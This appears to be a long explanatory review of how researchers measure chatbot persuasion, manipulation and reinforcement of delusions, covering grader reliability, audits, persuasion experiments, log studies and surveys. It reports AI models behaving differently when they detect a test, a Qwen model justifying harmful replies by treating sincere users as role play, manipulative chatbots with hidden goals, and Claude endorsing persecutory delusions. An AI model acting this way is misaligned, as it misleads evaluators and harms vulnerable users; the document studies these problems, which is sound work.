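GPT-4o attempted persuasion on most topics in every case, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on these choices. But its score could be 56% or 74% depending on them, so a difference of ten percentage points between two chatbots would mean little if they were tested with different users and graders.

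People and grader models agree fairly well on simple questions. When three researchers labelled whether each message in a sample was an attempt to persuade, GPT-4o matched their majority vote 84% of the time. It did much worse when asked to rate the strength of an attempt on a 100-point scale. It almost never gave the strength that the chatbot had been told to use, and it chose certain numbers, such as 85, far too often. The test therefore uses a yes-or-no measure.

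In Kirgis and colleagues' study, even the human graders disagreed about delusions. The correlation between the two research assistants' grades was 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and each assistant agreed somewhat more with GPT-5's grades than with the other's. The assistants mostly agreed about whether the chatbot had recommended outside help (0.68), but hardly at all about harmful advice (0.09), which one of them often marked as reinforcing a delusion instead. The ranking of the chatbots stayed the same whichever grader the team used, so the overall comparison is more reliable than the scores for individual behaviours.

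Random grading errors mostly make a result less precise, but errors correlated with what is being studied can produce an effect that doesn't exist, as happened in an audit of restaurant recommendations. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity for places to eat and drink in two areas of Bali. The 96 questions came from eight personas, such as a couple planning a date, and produced 2,208 answers. Pitenin had compiled a catalogue of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in the two areas, so, unlike most chatbot output, these answers could be checked against a catalogue. At least 85.6% of the venues never appeared in any answer.

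To count recommendations, a program had to match each name in an answer to a name on the list. In the first analysis, venues listed in Foursquare, an open database of places, were more likely to be recommended, with an odds ratio of 1.70 (1 means no association). When Pitenin corrected the matching errors and reanalyzed the same answers, the ratio fell to 0.84 and was no longer significant.

The program had made more mistakes with venues that were missing from Foursquare. Suppose equal numbers of venues are in the database and missing from it, and chatbots recommend 50 of each. If the program recognizes all 50 from the first group but only 30 from the second, being in the database will seem to make a venue more likely to be recommended. A grader that notices crude attempts at persuasion but misses subtle ones could cause a similar error. As chatbots became subtler, their scores would improve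 even if they tried to persuade just as much. Kowal and colleagues found that people, too, may be inconsistent in recognizing indirect attempts.

Pitenin disclosed that the study's funder, Norly, had a commercial interest in the subject. The correction removed a positive result, and the analysis plan was registered before the main data collection, both of which count in the study's favour.

### AI agents as auditors

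Language models can also play the user in an audit of a recommender. This makes the puppets more lifelike than a fixed rule would, but it raises some of the same doubts about realism. In Morosini and colleagues' audit of X, each agent read a post and decided whether to like it, follow the account, open the replies or move on. The researchers based the agents' 14 personas on US census data and a survey of political types. The agents viewed posts more than 200,000 times over 24 days.

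The algorithmic feed showed both left- and right-leaning agents more right-leaning posts than the chronological feed did. It did not show significantly more left-leaning posts overall, and right-leaning agents saw fewer of them.

The researchers also tested whether X responds to a user's apparent age, gender or location. They gave several accounts the same character and changed one detail in the profile. For a given character, they then calculated:

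response to the detail = average outcome with the changed profile − average outcome with the original profile

For example, two accounts could have the same progressive character but list different ages, 25 and 55. In ordinary data, younger and older users also behave differently, which might explain a difference in their feeds, but here both accounts follow the same instructions.

Changing these details made little difference on average across the characters. But the effects varied by character, and some went in opposite directions. About twice as many individual effects were significant as chance would produce. This is evidence that X responds to such details for some users, but it isn't clear which users, because roughly half of the significant effects may be flukes.

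Morosini and colleagues argue that any bias in the language model should cancel out, because the same model controls both accounts. This is reasonable for comparing the profiles, but it doesn't make the agents' behaviour realistic. If the agents never open a kind of post that a real teenager would open, the study can't show how X responds when someone does. The same design could test whether a chatbot gives different answers to users of different ages, but it would have the same limitation.

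### Testing the product people actually use

Most researchers test chatbots through a developer interface, which lets a program send thousands of messages. Ordinary users open a website or an app, where the company may add hidden instructions, safety filters and memories of past conversations. The company may also send sensitive messages to a different model.

Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT through both its website and the developer interface. For the website, research assistants copied every message into ChatGPT by hand and pasted the reply back. For the developer interface, the team used versions that OpenAI provides to match the ones in ChatGPT. The table gives the average intensity per turn.

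| | GPT-4o, developer interface | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, developer interface | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Recommending outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o looked much worse through the developer interface than in the product that people used. GPT-5 looked slightly better through the developer interface, although with only 14 conversations per column this difference could be due to chance. Someone who tested only the developer interface would have concluded that GPT-5 had less than a sixth of GPT-4o's negative behaviour, when in the product it had just under a third.

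Even the website test didn't cover memory, because the researchers used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next. DelusionEval has no memory system either. Someone who has discussed the same delusion with a chatbot every night for a month may get replies that neither test would produce.

Recommender audits have had a similar problem. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that most audits of TikTok used its website, although about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices and the website lacked many of the app's features. They built a way to run automated accounts in the app instead. The earlier results weren't necessarily wrong, because nobody had established whether the website and the app behaved alike.

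Two studies can name the same model and still test different things. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's developer interface with Spiral-Bench results from August for the same version name and the same 14 opening messages. Negative behaviours outweighed positive ones by about ten to one in August, but positive ones were well ahead in October. The Decoder's report that GPT-5 was among the safest models also dates from August, but it probably refers to a different version from the one OpenAI provides to match ChatGPT, so two researchers could have published opposite findings about "GPT-5" that month without either making a mistake.

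### Models that recognize a test

A chatbot may also behave differently if the conversation suggests that the user isn't real. If it behaves better when it detects a test, its score will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart jointly tested whether three AI agents would leak private data, using simulated users and grader models (Singapore AISI, 2026). They reported "simulation-aware behavior" from the agents. They also found that simulated users sometimes swapped roles with the agent they were meant to be asking for help, which would be an obvious clue that the user was simulated.

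Real conversations can also contain clues that a model is being tested. To protect the people in DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues gave them invented names. These sometimes included a professional title, which looks odd in a casual chat, and the researchers warn that a model might take this as a sign of an evaluation.

Doubting that a conversation is real can also make a chatbot behave worse. Moore and colleagues read the reasoning that one large Qwen model wrote before its replies, and found that the model often justified harmful answers by treating the conversation as fiction or role play, even though the users had been describing their own lives. That assumption would be more accurate with a theatrical simulated user, so the test could exaggerate how readily the model encourages delusions in people who seem sincere.

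The Attempt to Persuade Eval tells the chatbot that it is taking part in "a research study on persuasion". When Kowal and colleagues removed this sentence, along with the one about arguing for its life, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of attempted persuasion on harmful topics fell to 75%. Because they removed the two together, the fall may have had nothing to do with the mention of research.

A researcher can vary what a chatbot is told about whether it is being tested. *Cui Bono* describes an adaptation of the same test that told ChatGPT-4o either that it was being evaluated or that it was in real use, then asked for its opinion on 20 decisions about AI safety. The author expected more persuasion in the "real use" condition, which would have suggested deception, but the paper's title describes the persuasion as "non-deceptive". This is weak reassurance about newer models, because a model that is good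 at detecting tests may also detect that the claim of real use is part of one.

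## Randomized experiments on chatbot persuasion

Researchers have mostly used short experiments to test whether chatbots change people's minds. In these experiments, a chatbot instructed to persuade talks to a paid participant about a single issue. The effects are often large. About ten minutes of conversation can move the average opinion by around ten points on a 100-point scale, whereas the experiments on recommendations and feeds mostly found small changes or none.

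### The standard design

A participant rates agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns the participant either to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a comparison condition, often a chat about something unrelated. Afterwards the participant rates the statement again, and some researchers ask once more weeks or months later. The main result is:

persuasion effect = average opinion after the persuasive conversation − average opinion after the comparison condition

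If the first group averages 60 and the second 50, the effect is 10 points.

These experiments need a comparison group because people's answers before and after talking to a chatbot can also differ for other reasons. Suppose a researcher recruits only people who rate their belief in a conspiracy theory above 50. Some of them will have picked a higher number than they usually would, and will pick a lower one next time even if the chatbot doesn't persuade them. The comparison group's answers fall for the same reason, so subtracting that group's drop from the chatbot group's drop removes the error.

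### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, or into them

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked believers to describe a conspiracy theory and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo answered with counterevidence over three rounds, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated subject. The counterevidence reduced belief by about 20% on average, equivalent to a fall from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect remained two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true.

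The journal Science later published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which said that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues posted corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and the reduction was still about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, who led the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The finding therefore looks fairly secure.

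Chatbots can also spread falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue either for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The chatbots were allowed to lie, and they could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Participants rated the chatbots that promoted a theory as more informative than the ones that debunked it.

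Debunking did produce more of the very large changes in belief than promotion, and a later correction reversed the effect of promotion. When the researchers told the chatbots to use only accurate information, promotion became much less effective, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote a theory. The participants started out uncertain, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could convert someone who firmly rejects a theory.

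### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest set of experiments comes from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 by 10.5.

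The researchers then varied the chatbots to find out what made them persuasive.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the chatbot to provide facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalizing the arguments | 0.4 |

For the second change, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model picked the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9. That is roughly the same as the effect of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist doesn't need the largest model.

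No method of personalization increased persuasion by more than one point, a smaller effect than many people had feared. The researchers gave some chatbots the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases also used details such as age and political party.

The number of checkable claims seems to explain much of the rest. Prompts that produced more of these claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. However, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, an author of several of these studies, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A chatbot that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation may run out of accurate ones.

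Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) used a similar design during real campaigns. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports four experiments, on the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics, and the Canadian and Polish national elections of 2025. In the three elections, a chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. After three to five rounds of conversation, participants had moved towards that candidate more than people typically do after a video advertisement. This was true of both Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot and Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris one. Nature Asia (2025) pointed out that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is unclear.

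### How the comparison changes the answer

A chatbot can look very persuasive or not persuasive at all, depending on what the comparison group does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with a neutral chat and several kinds of human persuader. Everyone argued by text about the same ten British policy issues.

| Comparison condition | Chatbot's advantage (points) |
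|---|---|
| Chat about a non-political topic | About 13 |
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 4.1 |

The first row shows the effect of having a persuasive conversation instead of none. The other rows bear on whether a campaign would gain by replacing people with chatbots. The debaters were serious competition because they included four world champions, prepared in advance, and earned bonuses for persuading people.

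The debaters wrote 54 words per message in about a minute and a half, while the chatbots wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited a chatbot to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimate of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The chatbots' advantage therefore seems to come from how much they can write, and these results may not carry over to speech.

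In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversation with a fixed text by having some people read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. Conversation was 2.9 points more persuasive (41% more), which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. Most of the effect of a conversation may therefore come from reading arguments rather than from the exchange. Even the extra 2.9 points may be partly due to length, since a conversation usually contains far more than 200 words. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one.

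In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Chatbots that answered each person's own claim reduced belief more than either an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong did. This is evidence that arguments help, but the statement was very short, and a longer factual article might have worked as well as the chatbot.

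Some experiments compare a persuasive chatbot with one that discusses the same issue without taking a side. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either positive about it or balanced. Afterwards, those with the positive chatbot were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than those with the balanced one. In the same project, one openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income shifted people's views by 0.36 standard deviations relative to a chat about autumn.

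The topics and instructions also differed, so the gap between 0.17 and 0.36 isn't due only to the choice of baseline. But the balanced chatbot is the better baseline for judging a company that quietly slants its product, because its users would otherwise have asked an unslanted chatbot the same question. A chat about autumn is better for judging a campaign that starts conversations people wouldn't otherwise have had.

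### What people did afterwards

Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could get people to act, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral chat.

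The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but produced the smallest increase in signing, 16.2 points. Combining all the techniques produced the largest, 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. Someone who has always favoured nuclear disarmament can't become much more supportive, but may still need persuading to sign.

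Across chatbots and strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the effects on opinion and on signing. They could easily have missed a weak relationship, since one experiment compared 15 conditions and the other only eight, and the eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing. Still, all eight strategies raised signing, including some that had no significant effect on opinion, so a safety test that measured only opinions could have wrongly cleared a chatbot that gets people to act.

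Chatbots can also persuade people to give money. In the study with human experts, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

Persuasion can also change opinions more than behaviour. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts. Debunking a theory had a large positive effect on the posts, but promoting one had little effect, even though it increased belief in the theory.

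All these actions, including signing a petition, required little effort, and people took them soon after the conversation. None of these studies measured anything comparable to changing a vote or refusing a vaccine.

### How long the effects last

Most researchers who contacted participants again found that part of the effect had survived.

| Study | Time after the conversation | Effect remaining |
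|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, elections | Over 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), political issues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

In the last study, the average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

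Whether this decay matters depends on the purpose. A campaign that reaches voters in the last week before an election would keep most of the effect until polling day, while one in the spring would keep little. An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, a common objection to measuring opinions straight after a conversation.

### Capability, unprompted tendency and effect in use

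Nearly all these experiments measure capability, meaning how much a chatbot can persuade people when instructed to. They don't measure a chatbot's tendency to persuade unprompted, or its effect in use, when people choose whether to talk to it and what about. News reports can easily confuse the three, because "chatbots can change voters' minds" sounds like a statement about the chatbot on the reader's phone.

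In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tried to get closer to measuring a model's tendency to manipulate. The study tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to a version that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a version that had the same kind of goal but was not told to manipulate and was told not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one side.

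In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the first version contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% from the second. The two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's views, and both changed them more than the cards did. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the effect on people, at least for this model.

Even the second version had a covert goal, so the 8.8% is not the rate for an ordinary chatbot. To measure what a chatbot does unprompted, researchers would have to give it no side to argue for. The test of a small open model described earlier did this and found no attempts to persuade on clearly harmful topics, but it measured only the model's first reply to a simulated user.

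The slanted cards also make the results harder to interpret. For supplements, the chatbot version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. This could mean that the chatbot persuaded nobody, or that it persuaded fewer people than the cards did.

The effects also varied by outcome. On policy, the chatbots increased willingness to sign a petition but had no significant effect on donations. On investments, people staked more of their bonus but were not significantly more likely to ask for professional advice. Results in India mostly differed from those in the other two countries, so findings from one country may not apply elsewhere.

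Effect in use depends on how often persuasive conversations happen as well as how well they work. For one issue, a simple version is:

average effect among all users = share of users who have a persuasive conversation × average effect on those users

If 2% of users have such a conversation and it moves them by 10 points, the average user moves by 0.2 points. The standard experiment raises the share of people who have the conversation to 100% by paying them to take part. It also measures the effect on people who agreed to discuss an assigned topic, and they may respond differently from people who bring up politics themselves. Velez and colleagues also tested a hidden version over eight weeks of ordinary use and found about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation.

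### Why slanted videos had smaller effects

Liu and colleagues found little or no change in opinion after people watched slanted video recommendations, whereas a chatbot produced a ten-point shift. Much of the difference comes from how the comparison groups were treated. In the chatbot experiments, one group received a one-sided case and the other received nothing about the issue. In the video experiments, both groups watched videos about the same issue, and the slanted recommendations would have replaced only about half a video out of five.

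If videos were as persuasive as chatbots, five videos from one side would move people by 10 points, or 2 points per video. Replacing half a video from one side with half a video from the other would then move people by about 2 points, 1 for the half removed and 1 for the half added. The video experiments could reliably detect only shifts of at least 2 to 4 points, so they might have missed this one. Effects may not add up this neatly, but the two results would be compatible even if videos and chatbots were equally persuasive.

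They probably aren't, because a chatbot has several advantages:

- It argues for the exact statement in the survey, while a video about the minimum wage may barely touch on the questions the researchers ask.
- It can answer a person's own objections.
- The participant has to read and reply, and can't let it play in the background.

Timing helps explain the contrast with the Facebook experiments. Researchers usually measure a chatbot's effect within minutes, whereas participants in the Facebook experiments were exposed to news, friends and other influences for three months.

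### Could the experiments understate the influence of chatbots?

These experiments may exaggerate chatbots' influence, since few people would spend ten minutes arguing about basic income unless someone paid them. Velez and colleagues point out that the experiments could also understate it. Participants meet an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas a regular user may have talked to the same one for months, come to trust it, and told it a great deal about their life.

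The 2025 experiments found that personalization had a small effect, but they only partly show how much it can matter. The chatbots had information about a person's opinion, reasons and some background, but no record of what had worked in many earlier conversations with that person.

Suspicion may also have weakened the effects. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is biased, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning before the conversation also makes them harder to persuade. Participants in persuasion experiments can often guess that the chatbot is trying to persuade them. Someone who asks a familiar assistant for neutral advice does not expect it to argue for a position, and could be easier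 to influence.

Another trial varied whether people thought they were talking to a person or a machine. Its title, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*, implies that the AI label made the chatbot less persuasive. If so, a chatbot that passed for a human on social media might persuade more people than the same chatbot did in an experiment that labelled it as AI.

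Repetition could also matter. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each adds 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The effect just after each conversation would rise from 10 points to 14, then to 15.6, and would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. Later conversations might work less well if people get bored, grow suspicious or run out of opinions to change, or better if people come to trust the chatbot more. An experiment with a single conversation can't show which of these happens.

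## Chatbot logs, surveys and trials lasting weeks

Single-conversation experiments don't show how often persuasive or harmful conversations happen in ordinary use, or how months of talking to a chatbot affect someone. To find out, researchers have analysed companies' records of real conversations, surveyed users, and run trials lasting several weeks.

### How a log study works

A popular chatbot has too many conversations for people to read, and most are private. A company that wants to know how often something happens in them therefore takes a random sample and has a language model label each conversation using written definitions. People also label a smaller set, and researchers check how often the model's labels match. A model can also group similar conversations and summarize each group, so researchers can learn what typically happened without reading anyone's messages.

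*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The study looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or leading them to act against their own values. For example, a chatbot might convince someone that a forest threatened by developers is only scrubland, pressure someone who cares about the forest into putting the economy first, or draft a letter to the planners that doesn't say what the sender thinks.

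A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. A conversation had mild potential to distort the user's beliefs if the chatbot failed to correct a mistaken statistic, and severe potential if it confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

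| What the classifier found | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis | About 0.3% |

In some of the worst conversations, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" to endorse users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, users sent partners or relatives messages Claude had written and later regretted it.

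The rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use. A headline could therefore put the problem at fewer than one conversation in a thousand, counting only severe distortion of beliefs across all conversations, or at one in twelve, counting moderate or severe cases of any kind in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

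### How far to trust the classifier

Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts it as agreement when a person called a conversation moderate and the model called it severe. The first screening step also dropped about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone on to the second, which would make the rates too low.

Even a very accurate classifier can badly misestimate how common something rare is. Suppose 26 conversations in 100,000 are severe. If the classifier finds all 26 but also marks 50 harmless ones as severe, the count will be 76, almost three times the true number, even though 99.95% of its labels are correct. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise estimates.

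The signs of actual harm are even harder to interpret. If someone quits a job on Claude's advice and never mentions it, the conversation contains no record of it, so Sharma and colleagues regard their figures as probably a lower bound. But a user who tells Claude "you've opened my eyes" about a theory may have believed most of it already. In the most common pattern, users looked for confirmation of a belief, got it, and built on it. The log doesn't show what they would have believed if Claude had disagreed, or if they had taken the theory to an internet forum instead.

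### From conversations to people

Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. They can't estimate how many people those conversations would involve because they examined each conversation separately.

The share of conversations that are severe can differ greatly from the share of users who have one. Suppose a chatbot has a million users who each have 20 conversations a week. At a rate of 0.076%, 15,200 of those conversations are severe. If each involves a different person, 1.5% of users have a severe conversation that week. If they all come from people whose conversations are all severe, only 760 users, or 0.076%, have one. Extremist viewing on YouTube was similarly concentrated in a few people.

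In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* gave estimates for users as well as messages. The last column multiplies the user rates by 800 million, roughly the number of people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of messages | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% | 560,000 |
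| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.05% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These large numbers don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many people develop psychosis or mania without using a chatbot, and any group of 800 million users will include some people with these conditions. ChatGPT might have made their condition worse, persuaded them to see a doctor, or done neither. OpenAI also cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them could greatly change the estimates.

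An outsider can't tell from a weekly rate of 0.07% what share of users show signs of psychosis or mania over a year. It could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people show signs every week, to about 3.6%, if different people do each week.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports how often its models failed on mental health conversations, but OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases and notes that the error rates don't represent average use. Multiplying those rates by the number of users would give a large but meaningless total. OpenAI has also acknowledged that warning signs can be spread over many messages and become clear only over time, so a classifier that examines one conversation at a time can miss them.

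### Are harmful conversations becoming more common?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues looked further back using over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June.

Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the rise began. If the new models were the only cause, one would expect the rate to jump all at once, but it kept rising for months. People were also talking to Claude more about personal subjects, but that doesn't fully explain the rise either, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

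Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. People may also have complained less about broken code as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of those with ratings. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

Users also gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. They did so far less often when they had acted against their own values, presumably because many had noticed the problem by then. A company that judged its chatbot by ratings alone could easily mistake the first two kinds of conversation for successes.

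### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In a trial, researchers can decide who gets which chatbot. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

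The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Yes | Less loneliness and dependence with voice at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users |
| Personal or open-ended conversation | Yes | Slightly more loneliness with personal subjects, but less dependence |
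| Heavy or light use | No | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use among heavy users, and less time with other people |

The bottom row is the most alarming and the easiest to misreport. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so the trial's random assignment doesn't cover this comparison. Measuring everyone's loneliness at the start helps, but it can't account for what happens later. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT for longer, even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. The shrinking advantage of voice has the same weakness, because it also compares people who chose different amounts of use.

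The effects of the assigned conditions were mixed and mostly modest. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the results can show whether one way of using it is better than another, but not whether four weeks with it are better or worse for people than four weeks without it. The results also may not apply to companion apps such as Replika, which are built for emotional relationships and which people use for about four times as long as chatbots like ChatGPT.

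The same team also studied ordinary use in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They used a program to search over 3 million conversations for emotional content and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence.

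The trial and the logs therefore show the same pattern among heavy users, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. Both results are correlations with how much people chose to use the chatbot, so the same bias could have produced both. The logs still show that the pattern isn't limited to paid volunteers.

Velez and colleagues' trial of a chatbot with a hidden slant lasted eight weeks, twice as long, and measured political views. These moved only about a tenth as much as after one openly persuasive conversation. If persuasion simply added up across conversations, eight weeks should have had the larger effect. But a hidden slant can presumably work only when the subject comes up, and a chatbot that has to stay inconspicuous can't argue as hard. The trial is good evidence against a large effect from this kind of slant on the average user. It provides little evidence about the people in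 OpenAI's table, because any ordinary sample would include a handful of them at most.

### Do AI friends make people lonely?

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. AI friends may make young people lonely, or lonely people may be more likely to look for an AI friend, which is called reverse causation.

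An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely. Of these, 180 start using an AI friend, and so do 150 of the other 700, for a total of 330 users (33%). Suppose also that the AI friend has no effect on anyone.

| | AI friend | No AI friend |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 180 | 120 |
| Not lonely | 150 | 550 |
| Share who are lonely | 55% | 18% |

The users are three times as likely as non-users to be lonely, although the chatbot changed nobody. Now suppose it cures 30 users of loneliness. 45% of the users would still be lonely, two and a half times the rate among non-users, so a chatbot that helps people would look harmful in a survey.

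AI friends could also be making people lonelier, for example by taking up time they would have spent with others. A one-time survey would give much the same results in either case. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could cause both loneliness and the use of AI friends. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), which quotes the report, adds that around 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. So most of those with an AI companion presumably had human friends too, but we don't know whether they saw them less often than before.

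### How many people ask AI about elections

Surveys are much better at measuring exposure, such as how many voters consult chatbots about an election, which persuasion experiments can't reveal.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll in which 21% of US adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November 2026 midterms. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, conducted the poll. But *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults were using chatbots for election information, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October.

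The polls asked about different things. AP-NORC included people who only planned to use AI, some of whom may never have done so. "AI" is also broader than "chatbots", since it could include the AI summaries that appear above search results. Another survey, by AP-NORC (2026) and the non-profit USAFacts, found that the share of adults using AI search results daily had risen from 7% to 15% in two years, and the share using chatbots daily from 6% to 11%.

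Suppose asking AI about the election moved people's opinions by an average of 3 points towards one party. The average shift across all adults would be 0.63 points if 21% of them had asked, and 0.24 points if 8% had. A campaign strategist or a regulator would care about this difference, but a better persuasion experiment couldn't show which exposure figure is right.

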